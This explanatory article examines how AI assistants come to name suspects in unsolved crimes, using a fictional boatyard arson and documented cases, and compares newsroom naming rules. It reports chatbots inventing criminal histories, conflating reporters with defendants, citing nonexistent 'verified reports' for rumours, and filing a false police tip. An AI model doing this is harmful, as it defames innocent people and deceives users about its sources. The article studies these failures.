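# Rules for AI assistants that name suspects in unresolved criminal cases

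## What does it mean for an assistant to name a suspect?

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Assistants include chatbots, the AI summaries above search results, and agents that carry out tasks for a user. People who ask them about a crime often want to know who did it. Once a court has given its final verdict, an assistant can report that. Until then the case is unresolved, even if the police have arrested or charged someone, and the most anyone can name is a suspect, meaning a person who investigators believe may have committed the crime. Calling someone a suspect does not imply that they have been charged or are guilty.

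### The stages of a criminal case

How strongly being named as a suspect indicates guilt depends on how far the case has progressed. Suppose a fire destroys a boatyard in Port Ellery, an invented American town, and kills the night watchman. Someone reports the fire and the police open a file, but nobody knows yet whether it was a crime. California's police forces report a fire as arson only after an investigation has found that someone set it on purpose, according to the California Department of Justice's *Crime in California 2025* (2026). Even courts sometimes convict people of crimes that never happened. The National Registry of Exonerations, which records American convictions later overturned, has a category for these cases, and its examples include accidents and suicides, according to a passage reproduced by the blogger HL (2026). Many reports never lead to a suspect. Californian police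 cleared 34.5% of arsons in 2025, usually by arresting someone.

In Port Ellery, detectives want to talk to Corin Tasker, whom the yard's owner sacked a week before the fire. They call him a "person of interest". The term has no meaning in the justice system, as MPR News' *'Person of interest' presents dilemma for journalists* (2015) points out, and the public hears "suspect" anyway. A spokesman for an association of police chiefs told the American Journalism Review that the term is often a euphemism, and that police sometimes maintain a man isn't really a suspect so that he will answer questions without first hearing his rights. The phrase became prominent after the 1996 bombing at the Atlanta Olympics, when suspicion fell publicly on Richard Jewell, an innocent security guard. FindLaw's *Why police and the FBI should be wary* argues that police learned from that affair to avoid the word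 "suspect", when they should have learned not to name people too early.

Suppose the detectives then find fuel on Tasker's boots. He is now a suspect in the full sense, though the public may not hear of it. The U.S. Courts explain in their guide for journalists that most federal investigations stay confidential and that search warrant applications stay sealed at least until the search is over.

An arrest is usually the first stage that outsiders can see, and it is based on suspicion. In England and Wales the police can arrest someone, release them on bail without charge and keep investigating. The Home Office's *Police custody and pre-charge bail, year ending March 2025* (2026) counts 304,709 people whose pre-charge bail ended during the year, 47% of whom had been on bail for more than three months. A further 110,077 had been "released under investigation", which has no conditions or time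 limit. Some police forces sent no data, so the true totals are higher. Most of these people spent weeks or months after their arrest without being charged.

Of the 216,073 adult felony arrests in California with a final outcome on record for 2025, 61.2% ended in conviction, according to state figures. Courts dismissed the case or acquitted in 20.2%, prosecutors rejected or otherwise resolved 15.9%, and police released the remaining 2.7%. Of the arrests that reached a court outcome, about three quarters ended in conviction. The 61.2% is not the chance that a particular suspect is guilty, because the figures pool every kind of felony, from drug possession to murder, and a dismissal does not show that the person was innocent. An arrest that prosecutors reject one year and revive the next can also appear twice.

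A charge is the state's formal accusation and opens the prosecution. In most American federal felony cases, it comes from a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens. Only prosecutors present evidence to them; neither the accused nor a defence lawyer is in the room. At least twelve must find "probable cause", which Protect Democracy's *A guide to understanding the federal grand jury* paraphrases as a reasonable basis to believe that the person committed a crime. A grand jury can decline to indict, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Charging* notes, and states may bring charges without a grand jury. A charge therefore carries more weight than an arrest, but the defence has not yet presented its case.

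At trial, the standard rises to proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the government bears the entire burden. If the jury finds a federal defendant not guilty, the defendant goes free, and the government can neither appeal nor bring the same charge again, according to *Federal court process*, by the Federal Public Defender, District of New Jersey. Few cases reach trial, because nearly 90% of federal criminal cases end in a guilty plea, which a judge must find voluntary before accepting.

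Legal systems differ on whether a convicted person is still presumed innocent while an appeal is pending. American courts treat the presumption as ending when the trial court convicts. European Union rules preserve it until the decision on guilt is final, as European Law Blog's *The Presumption of Innocence (and the Right to be Present at Trial)* (2016) explains. Final verdicts can also be wrong. MSUToday's *MSU professor's report reveals nearly 150 exonerations in 2024* (2025) reports that the United States exonerated 147 people that year, who had lost an average of 13.5 years each. But a final verdict is the only point at which an institution has heard both sides and answered the user's question.

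### Whom the presumption of innocence binds

The presumption of innocence is a right under Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 32* (2007) explains that the prosecution must prove the charge, the accused gets the benefit of the doubt, and the state must treat the accused in keeping with this presumption. Refusing bail does not affect the presumption, and nobody should take a long pre-trial detention as a sign of guilt.

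The UN Committee holds public authorities to a stricter standard than the media. "All public authorities" have a duty not to prejudge a trial, for instance by publicly affirming that the accused is guilty, while the media "should avoid" coverage that undermines the presumption of innocence. Article 4 of a 2016 EU directive, in the chapter on the presumption of innocence, similarly covers public statements by public authorities but leaves prosecutors free to argue for guilt. The Committee found against Belarus over public accusations made before any verdict, but the media at fault in that case were under state control, according to the CCPR Centre's *Factsheet Art 14*.

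A private company that runs an assistant is therefore outside the rule in its strict form. Defamation law, privacy law and its own policies may still restrain it, but the presumption governs how the state treats people, not what private citizens believe. A neighbour in Port Ellery who has heard about the boots may reasonably think that Tasker probably did it, and say so over dinner. It is debatable whether an assistant is more like the neighbour or the police chief. It has no power over Tasker's liberty, but it may give the same opinion to thousands of people, some of them future jurors, in the tone of a reference work.

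### Two claims that look alike

Suppose a police chief announces that officers have arrested Corin Tasker over a fire at a boatyard, and a user asks an assistant about the fire. "Police have arrested Corin Tasker" describes a public event that anyone can check against the chief's statement. If the assistant instead says "Corin Tasker set the fire," it is making a claim about what happened at the boatyard that night, which a search cannot confirm because no court has ruled on it.

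The difference between reporting that someone is a suspect and saying that he is guilty is clear when spelled out, but ordinary prose blurs it. "The arsonist, Corin Tasker" presents an arrested man as guilty, and a sentence about "Tasker's motive" also assumes his guilt. If a user asks "Who burned down the boatyard?" and the assistant answers only "Corin Tasker", it has accused him of arson and of causing a death, even if its only source was the chief's statement.

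The checkable claim can also go out of date. If the police release Tasker without charge nine days later, it is still true that they arrested him, but answering "police have arrested Corin Tasker" would badly mislead the user.

The distinction is harder to apply when, for example, an attacker dies at the scene in front of fifty witnesses. No trial will ever take place, so the case stays unresolved under the definition used here. People can know things about such a case, but from evidence that somebody has published and put their name to. An assistant can therefore still tell the user who concluded what.

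### Three ways to come up with a name

When an assistant gives Tasker's name and attributes it to the police chief, it is repeating an official naming, which is an on-the-record identification by police, prosecutors or a court. A tip from an unnamed officer to a reporter doesn't count, however well placed the officer is.

Meanwhile, people on a local forum have decided that the yard's owner, Edda Vollmer, burned it down for the insurance. No official has said this. An assistant that names Vollmer to a user is repeating an unofficial accusation. Even if the assistant attributes the claim carefully ("forum users claim that...") and describes the thread accurately, that does little to protect her. The user, who would never have read the forum, now connects her with a killing.

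Finally, the assistant may name someone whom no published source has accused. Asked about the fire, for example, it might answer "Piers Lanyon", the newspaper reporter whose byline is on every article about it. An assistant might also reach a new name by reasoning, such as by comparing tide tables with mooring records, and it might be right. In both cases, the accusation starts with the assistant. The accusation may also go to the police rather than to a member of the public. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (October 2026) reported on a model that had filled in a police tip form.

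Which of these a user gets depends partly on how the assistant produces its answer. It may rely on what the model learned in training. The model then generates words that fit the patterns it has absorbed, without consulting an article, and its knowledge stops at the date its training text ends. That text may include Tasker's arrest but not his release. Or the assistant may use retrieval, looking up web pages or posts when the user asks and writing its answer from them. Retrieval can find the chief's statement or, just as easily, the forum. Either process could produce Lanyon's name. A false statement that a model presents as fact without a source is called a hallucination.

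### What people stand to lose

Naming the wrong person damages their reputation and sometimes puts them in danger, since angry people can look up an address as easily as a news story. A guilty suspect can be harmed too. If Tasker did set the fire, he still has a right to jurors who haven't already made up their minds. American defendants can argue that local publicity has made an impartial jury impossible to find and ask a judge to move the trial, but moving it may not help if the publicity is nationwide.

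Withholding a name can also do harm. If Tasker has fled and the police want the public to look out for him, an assistant that won't give his name is withholding a safety warning. Naming people who have been arrested also helps the public watch the police. A state is dangerous if it can arrest people and no one is free to name them, and the UN committee describes public hearings as a safeguard for the individual as well as for society. Much of the material is public by design, and the U.S. Courts' guide shows reporters where to find indictments and unsealed warrants. Fair Trials' *Innocent Until Proven Guilty* (2022) criticizes how often authorities and media violate the presumption of innocence, but accepts that the presumption has to be balanced against open justice and free speech. Naming a suspect can also protect someone else. If a user has read the forum and asks about Vollmer, telling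 them that the police have arrested a different person serves them better than saying nothing.

Naming a suspect becomes easier to justify as the case proceeds. When Tasker is only a person of interest, the public learns very little from his name and he stands to lose a great deal. Once he is on trial in open court, an assistant that withholds his name protects almost nobody.

### Why newspaper rules do not simply carry over

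Newspapers have long weighed these interests, but their accusations are public, so the person accused can see them and call the editor or a lawyer. An AI assistant answers each user in private. Lanyon may never learn that it called him an arsonist, or how many users saw that answer.

There is also no fixed text. The wording changes from one answer to the next, so one user reads that police have arrested Tasker and another reads that Tasker killed a man. An editor can correct an article, but correcting an assistant means changing its tendency to produce certain sentences.

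Most newspapers write with one country's law in mind, even though they have foreign readers. An AI assistant answers people in both Minneapolis and Manchester, and in Britain a person under investigation can generally expect privacy until the police bring a charge.

Finally, no editor reads the answer before it goes out, calls the police to check whether Tasker is still in custody, or holds the answer back because it seems poorly supported. The company has to build those judgments into training, instructions and filters before the crimes happen. But while an old article about Tasker's arrest can sit online unchanged for years, an assistant writes each answer afresh and, if it checks the news, can include his release on the day it happens.

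## How do assistants come to name the wrong person?

Both training and web search can lead an assistant to the wrong name, and one answer can contain mistakes from both. The documented cases show five ways this happens. Many of the cases involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, partly because Grok answers questions in public on the social network X, where reporters can see its mistakes. False accusations by other assistants tend to surface only when the accused person happens to ask the assistant about himself.

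### Inventing a culprit

Suppose a user asks who burned down the boatyard in Port Ellery, and the assistant cannot search the web. Its training text may include one short local article about the fire, but it also includes thousands of reports about other fires, in which a name, an age and a charge often follow the description of the damage. The assistant has learned from these how to write a sentence naming a suspect, but it has almost no information about which name belongs there.

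Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) why models make such mistakes even if everything in their training text is true. They asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three popular chatbots, answering without searching the web, each gave a different wrong title for his doctoral dissertation.

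"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that writing a true statement is harder than recognizing one. If a model often can't tell a true birthday from a false one, it will also write false ones, and its error rate in writing will be at least about twice its error rate in judging. Models learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model has to memorize each one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has finished only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

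Who committed a particular crime is a similar kind of fact, because a model can't infer from the name Corin Tasker whether that person sets fires. Models seldom make mistakes about a notorious murderer who appears in thousands of documents, but they are more likely to make them about the suspect in a small-town case, who may appear in only one.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Developers train models further, partly to stop them from making things up, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this by rewarding guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Suppose a model is 30% sure of a name. If a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns zero. They propose telling the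 model how sure it must be before it answers, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the same guess loses six points on average.

This argument about incentives doesn't establish how much of the guessing the tests cause, but it does show why it is odd to grade all questions alike. A wrong guess about a killer can ruin someone, which is far worse than the nuisance of a wrong birthday. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties would ideally reflect real-world harm, but they think it is impractical to work them out for every use.

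Invented accusations can be detailed. ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom nobody had accused of anything, that he had murdered two of his children. It also falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. According to *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023), such false crime reports often include everything a real report would. The model may even attribute an invented quotation to an invented article in a reputable newspaper.

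### Mixing up people in the same story

Some false accusations have a recognizable origin. ChatGPT 3.5 falsely claimed that Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, was liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Henderson and two colleagues, including Lemley, suggest that the model may have linked him to the offence because he has written academic articles about trade secrets. Conflation means attaching one person's acts or record to another.

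In 2024, the German journalist Martin Bernklau, who had covered trials for years, typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it would pick up his articles. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) reports that Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers. The crimes were those of defendants whose trials he had covered. Copilot also gave out his contact details, according to the AI Incident Database's *Martin Bernklau*. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* warns that the same thing could happen to lawyers and judges.

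Bylines probably explain much of this. Bernklau's name appeared on his reports of many crimes, and because German newspapers often leave out a defendant's full name, his may have been the only full name in many of the articles. To answer correctly, Copilot had to distinguish the reporter from the defendant.

Models sometimes fail to use a fact that rules someone out, even when they can state it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote paragraphs that fitted two similar scientists equally well, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to choose the other. Across 2,925 questions, eight set-ups using GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose wrongly between 2.5% and 37% of the time. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

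Hu and colleagues propose that a model names the wrong person because it favors the more common association. For example, when a prompt describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity," a model may choose Albert Einstein over Enrico Fermi, as if the word "not" were missing, because texts about relativity mention Einstein so often. In their mathematical model, when the prompt doesn't distinguish clearly enough between two candidates, the odds of a wrong answer depend on how often each association appeared in training.

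Those tests involved scientists, offered two options and allowed no web search, so their percentages are not rates of false accusation. The mechanism is still worrying for anyone the police have cleared. A great many articles mention Richard Jewell alongside the Atlanta bombing, and a single fact about how the story ended separates him from the bomber. Jewell's innocence is now famous, but someone wrongly suspected of a local crime might have only one short article reporting that the police were wrong.

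### Repeating a rumour

Web search does not prevent conflation either. On September 10, 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. CBS News found that late the next evening, Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, falsely identified Hunter Kozak as the person of interest the FBI was seeking. Kozak was the last person to ask Kirk a question before the shooting. Google said its systems might have misinterpreted web content or missed some context, and the statement no longer appeared by morning.

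Assistants that search the web can also repeat accusations that other people have invented. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reported that while the gunman was still at large, an account posing as a Fox television station in Reno posted the name and photograph of Michael Mallinson. When users asked Grok whether the rumour was true, its reply began "Based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News" and called Mallinson the alleged suspect and a registered Democrat from Utah. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) points out that none of those outlets had reported this. Mallinson was a 77-year-old retired banker who lived in Toronto and was there at the time. NDTV reported that he was "shocked" by thousands of posts that labelled him the culprit.

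The name came from a rumour, but the "verified reports" did not exist. Citing them did much of the damage, because it made an anonymous post seem confirmed by three large newsrooms. Grok had probably gone back to making things up, since sentences that name a suspect in a famous shooting usually cite outlets like these. It made a similar error after the Bondi Beach shooting in Australia in December 2025. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that Grok cited CNN among its sources when it misidentified a man in a photograph as an Israeli hostage.

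CBS News counted ten posts in which Grok misidentified the Kirk suspect before officials named Tyler Robinson. Grok later generated a correction, but posts with the wrong man's name and face were already circulating. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies AI at Penn State, told CBS that people are more likely to trust a machine than a stranger online. If so, a rumour becomes more believable when an assistant repeats it, even if the assistant has no information beyond the rumour.

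In an earlier case the system worked roughly as its owner intended. Before the authorities named the gunman who shot at Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, a Grok news summary on X misidentified him and said he belonged to antifa, a loose network of people on the far left. The Wall Street Journal's *Elon Musk Wants His AI Bot to Deliver the News* (2024) traces this and other false items to jokes, rumours and confusion on the platform. One headline said that Kamala Harris had been shot, apparently because X users were being sarcastic about an old slip of the tongue by Joe Biden.

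Musk had described the feature a month earlier as a way to "sum up the aggregated input from millions of users". By that description, Grok gave the wrong name because it fairly summarized input that was wrong. The same line beneath every item warned readers that Grok could make mistakes and that they should verify its output, but it did not indicate that this name was doubtful.

### The right person with an invented past

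An assistant can name the right suspect and still make a false accusation. On June 29, 2025, someone shot at firefighters in Coeur d'Alene, Idaho, killing two and injuring a third. Officials identified the suspect as Wess Roley, 20, whom they had found dead at the scene. Grok then claimed that police had arrested Roley in 2024 for attacking a woman with a knife, that he had pleaded guilty to misdemeanor assault, and that a court had ordered him to stay away from his family after he threatened them. One post repeating these claims got 1.8 million views.

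Tuquero (2025), in *Grok made up details about Idaho shooting suspect Wess Roley*, checked Grok's claims about Roley for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The sheriff's office had run a national search and found no criminal record, though it noted that courts can seal juvenile records. Officials in the Arizona county where Roley used to live also found no cases against him. Local police had dealt with him five times over minor matters such as trespassing and welfare checks.

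Divorce records from 2015 show that a judge ordered Roley's father to stay away from Roley and his mother. Grok may have turned this into an order against Roley, which would be another conflation, but that is a guess.

A rule that only requires the police to have named someone would have allowed Grok's answer. The name was correct and official, which probably made the rest easier to believe. A history of knife attacks also makes a killing seem in character, and American courts often keep a defendant's earlier crimes from jurors for that reason. Assistants also get smaller details wrong. After the governor of Utah named Robinson, some of Grok's posts called him a registered Republican and others a nonpartisan voter, according to CBS News. The records showed no party affiliation.

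### A true headline made false

In December 2024 some iPhone owners received a notification under the BBC's logo that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had recently arrested Mangione over the killing of Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive, but he had not shot himself and the BBC had not reported that he had. Apple's software had condensed several BBC headlines into one alert. *New Apple AI Tool Botches a Serious News Headline* (Johnson, 2024) reports that the other two items in it, about Syria and South Korea, were correct. The BBC complained, and Apple declined to comment, according to Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines*.

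The alert named nobody new, but some readers could have taken a suicide attempt as a confession. The software was using a good source, so it would have passed any test of where its information came from. It also attributed to the BBC a sentence that no BBC journalist had written.

In *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the programmer Simon Willison mentions a similar mistake, in which the same feature shortened a New York Times headline about an international arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". The shortened version reported an arrest when there was only a warrant. In crime reporting, words such as "alleged" and "police say" can look expendable, but they often keep a sentence from declaring someone guilty.

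Longer summaries have related faults. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Only a small fraction of these claims were fabricated; the others lacked a citation. Google replied that an Overview sometimes draws on several pages.

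### Why the first hours are the worst

Right after a crime, many people want to know who did it, but almost nobody who knows a suspect's name will release it. Police and reporters are still investigating, while anyone with a social media account can post a guess. The model's training ended before the crime, so the assistant has to rely on whatever its search finds.

Assistants are now good at using a reliable page when one exists. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC articles, usually within a day of the articles' publication, over fourteen days in February 2026. The best four answered more than 90% correctly. Without web search, accuracy fell to between 51% and 61%. Scores also dropped by 16 to 17 points on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words,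 as they normally do.

The errors came mostly from the search. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a summary of the study by two of the researchers, attributes 39% of wrong answers to failing to find relevant material and another 33% to using a related page that reported different facts. Chatbots that found the right page almost always took the right answer from it. But the questions came from published articles, so a right page always existed. In the first hours after a shooting, there may be no page that correctly names the gunman, and the nearest match may be a rumour. Search engines also find the BBC easily, but are likely to have more trouble finding a newspaper in a town like Port Ellery.

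*AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, covers June 2025, when two Minnesota lawmakers were shot. It reports that reliable information about breaking news was often scarcer than false claims or slower to appear. NPR describes a working paper by the political scientist Morgan Wack that found more errors where questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce.

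Many users have heard a name by then, and they unintentionally make errors more likely by putting it in their questions. They may ask why Michael Mallinson shot Charlie Kirk, a question that already contains the accusation. Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in some of their questions to create a false premise. Four leading models that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. Noticing the false premise didn't guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of them but gave the right answer only 55% of the time.

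Chatbots tend to become more accurate once journalists have checked a claim. In a five-month trial, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact identified 39 major chatbot errors. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept repeating the error. Errors can also persist because reputable outlets publish rumours too. When Talbot and Olson asked eleven chatbots about a Chinese military cargo plane that had supposedly flown to Iran, six repeated the claim as fact. By then the claim had been online for six days, and The Telegraph had published it.

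### What NewsGuard's audits measured

NewsGuard has tested the leading chatbots regularly since 2024. It picks ten false claims that are spreading online and asks about each in three ways (Euronews, 2025). One prompt is neutral, one assumes that the claim is true, and one tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Testing eleven chatbots produces 330 responses, and for each one NewsGuard records whether the chatbot repeated the claim, refuted it or declined to answer.

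NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames live web search. The chatbots used to say that their training data stopped at a certain date, or decline to comment on sensitive subjects. Now they search and answer, and sometimes treat an unreliable site as credible.

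NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and the June audit fill in part of the year between.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Refuted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Refutations also rose over the year, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard's broader fail rate, which counts refusals as failures, fell from 49% to 35%, as NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in its press release. Whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on how bad a refusal is. A refusal is not much use to someone who wants to know if a cargo plane landed in Iran, but it would have been far better for Michael Mallinson than the answer Grok gave.

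The near-doubling also depends partly on which months are compared. If NewsGuard had compared August 2024 with July 2025, the rate of false answers would have risen from 18% to 20%. Ten claims are a small sample, so a few especially convincing ones can shift a month's average a lot. Chatbots also differed widely. In August 2025 Claude repeated 10% of the false claims and Gemini about 17%, according to The Decoder, while Perplexity, which had refuted every claim a year earlier, repeated nearly half.

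NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. That rate is lower than in August but about the same as in June 2025. It is not the error rate for ordinary news questions, because NewsGuard tests only false claims and a third of its prompts are deliberately hostile. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject because it supplies data that AI developers use to prevent such errors.

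A gentler test in July 2026 had somewhat better results. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of fifteen false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them. The chatbots refuted the story about three-quarters of the time. They left it unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, but AI summaries on search pages left it unchallenged more often than either. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

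NPR was strict about where in an answer the correction came. When asked about a fake report on Ukrainian soldiers in France, Meta AI presented the claim as genuine news and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. An answer that accuses someone in its first line and expresses doubt only in its sixth paragraph would do similar harm, because many readers will have stopped reading by then.

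### Which of these faults better models have reduced

Models have improved most at avoiding plain invention. ChatGPT's story about Lemley and trade secrets came from version 3.5, and version 4 did not repeat it. The software researcher Martin Monperrus, who does not consider himself a public figure, has been asking models about himself. He found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 invented nothing, although GPT-5.1 got two facts wrong in November 2025. But he is only one person, with an unusual name and an academic career, and models might do worse with a plumber who shares a name with a murderer. Regularly updated figures for false statements about private people are hard to find.

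Broader tests show that models still guess. The testing company Artificial Analysis tests models' factual knowledge across economically relevant fields. Its hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly. The lowest rate in November 2025 was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and GPT-5's was more than three times as high (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

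In the late 2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, Claude Fable 5.1 has the most correct answers, at 68%. Its overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 46. This implies that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it doesn't get right. Newer models answer far more questions correctly, so they have fewer occasions to guess, but this one still usually guesses when it lacks the answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate.

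Conflation has been harder to reduce. In July 2026, Hu and colleagues published error rates ranging from 2.5% to 37%. Some of the errors involved facts that the models could state correctly when asked, so more knowledge alone won't remove them, but the lowest rate shows that some set-ups almost avoid the problem. Rumours are harder still, because a more capable model that searches in the first hour after a shooting finds the same posts as a weaker one. It can do better only by recognizing that none of those posts is good enough evidence to name anyone.

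Not every product uses the best model available. As Willison understands it, the Mangione alert came from a model with three billion parameters, small enough to run on the phone. Companies have good reasons to use small, cheap models for notifications and other text they generate in huge quantities. People read that text quickly, often without opening the article.

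## What do newsrooms require before they name a suspect?

News editors face much the same problem as AI assistants in the first hours after a crime, when several names are circulating and hardly anyone can vouch for them. Newsrooms have written rules for this, which differ greatly between countries. An American newspaper could print a man's full name while a British one calls him "a 34-year-old man" and a Dutch one calls him "Corin T."

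We can compare them using a slightly different version of the boatyard case. Police have arrested Corin Tasker on suspicion of murdering the night watchman but have not charged him. They have announced only that a 34-year-old man is in custody. A local website, the Port Ellery Beacon, then publishes his full name, which it got from a neighbour. Other newsrooms have to decide whether to use it.

### The United States names almost everyone

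American newsrooms usually name the people whom police arrest. The media scholars Maggie Jones Patterson and Romayne Smith Fullerton interviewed nearly 200 reporters and media experts in ten countries (*Tell-all crime reporting is a peculiarly American practice*, Nieman Lab, 2021). Most of the American reporters regretted the harm naming does but regarded it as collateral damage. They saw their first duty as keeping watch on the police, who they believed should never be able to arrest people in secret. Naming is also fairly safe for them legally, because American law generally protects accurate reports of official announcements.

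In June 2021, the Associated Press, a news agency whose members include most mainstream American outlets, stopped naming suspects in brief stories about minor crimes. John Daniszewski, its vice president for standards, explained the change in *Why we're no longer naming suspects in minor crime stories*. AP often picks up these stories from local members because they are odd. It rarely follows up on them, so it may never learn that prosecutors dropped the charge or that a jury acquitted the suspect. The story stays online, and the person may lose a job over it years later.

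Under the policy, an editor first considers whether the story is worth running. If it is, but AP is unlikely to cover the case beyond the arrest, AP leaves out the suspect's name and mugshot and doesn't link to other stories that give the name. The decision depends on whether AP expects to be able to report how the case ended, regardless of how strong the evidence is.

None of this helps Tasker, because Daniszewski gives murder as an example of a crime in which AP will still name suspects, partly because the public may need the name for its safety. AP also exempts searches for fugitives. An AP reporter would presumably want the name from the police rather than a neighbour, but AP would publish it once the police gave it.

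The ban on links matters for assistants too. If an assistant leaves out a shoplifting suspect's name but links to a local article that includes it, readers can still learn her name by clicking.

### England and Wales usually wait for a charge

If Port Ellery were in England, most newsrooms would withhold Tasker's name. The leading case on the subject concerns an American who ran a regional division of a listed company, and whom the courts call ZXC to keep his identity secret. A British law enforcement agency had been investigating the company's activities in a foreign country since 2013. In 2016 it sent that country's government a confidential letter asking for banking and business records. The letter set out the evidence so far and the agency's suspicion that ZXC had helped to deceive his own company about the value of an asset. The agency asked for secrecy because suspects might tamper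 with documents or witnesses. Someone leaked a copy to a Bloomberg reporter, and Bloomberg published the information about ZXC, although the agency had warned that this could damage the investigation.

ZXC sued for misuse of private information. Unlike a libel claim, this kind of claim can succeed even if everything in the article is true. The court first considers whether the claimant could reasonably expect privacy and, if so, whether the publisher's freedom of expression outweighs the claimant's privacy. The trial judge found for ZXC and barred Bloomberg from publishing the information again in England and Wales. The judge also awarded ZXC £25,000 for distress, but nothing for harm to his reputation.

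In *Bloomberg LP v ZXC* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a person under criminal investigation can, in general, reasonably expect information about the investigation to stay private until they are charged. Hamblen and Stephens wrote the judgment, which rejected Bloomberg's appeal. Bloomberg had already lost an earlier appeal in the case.

The UK Supreme Court rejected Bloomberg's argument that readers know about the presumption of innocence and can tell a suspect from a criminal. The presumption is a rule for criminal trials, according to the court's summary of the ruling, *Bloomberg LP (Appellant) v ZXC (Respondent)* (2022). The question in a privacy case is how other people, including the suspect's own circle, will react to the news. The BBC had already lost on this point in 2018, over its coverage of a police investigation into the singer Cliff Richard. The judge in that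 case thought an investigation carries some stigma "no matter how often one says it should not".

The protection applies even when the crime is more serious. Hamblen and Stephens cite a man whom police arrested after the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing and released without charge. A judge held that he could reasonably expect his arrest to stay private. They also cite Christopher Jefferies, whose position was close to Tasker's. Police arrested Jefferies, who was innocent, on suspicion of murder. Newspapers vilified him at length, and he left his home and changed his appearance. Several papers libelled him, and the press also committed contempt of court.

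The ruling has limits, and they matter as much as the holding:

- It is a starting point for the court, which still looks at the facts of each case. Someone who riots in the street, for example, can't expect privacy about it.
- A newspaper may publish private information if the public interest is strong enough.
- After a charge the expectation ends, because criminal courts are open.
- It covers what the state's investigators suspect. It does not cover wrongdoing that journalists uncover themselves.
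- Information can become so widely known that it is no longer private, which is a question of degree.

The last of these applies to the Beacon's story. One article on a small site probably doesn't make Tasker's name common knowledge, so a careful national newspaper would still leave it out. If hundreds of sites copied the article, the paper's lawyers might advise differently. A suspect can lose his privacy because enough people have repeated his name, and an assistant that gave the name to everyone who asked would contribute to that.

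The Editors' Code, which most British newspapers follow, adds little for an adult like Tasker because its clause on crime mainly covers relatives and children. Under that clause, editors should generally not name anyone under 18 between their arrest and their first appearance in a youth court.

### What British police give out

British newsrooms seldom have an official name to print before charge, because the police seldom release one. The national guidance for England and Wales is the College of Policing's *Arrests, charges and judicial outcomes*. It allows forces to name someone they have arrested or suspect only in exceptional circumstances and for a policing purpose, such as a threat to life or the search for a wanted person. Otherwise forces can give the person's age, gender and home town, the alleged offence, and whether the person is in custody or on bail. In a small place even these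 details may identify the person, and then forces should give less.

A reporter who calls the police with Tasker's name will hear "we neither confirm nor deny". Officers should give this standard answer whether or not the name is right, so the lack of a police denial is not evidence for the Beacon's story. An assistant summarizing the coverage could easily mistake it for evidence.

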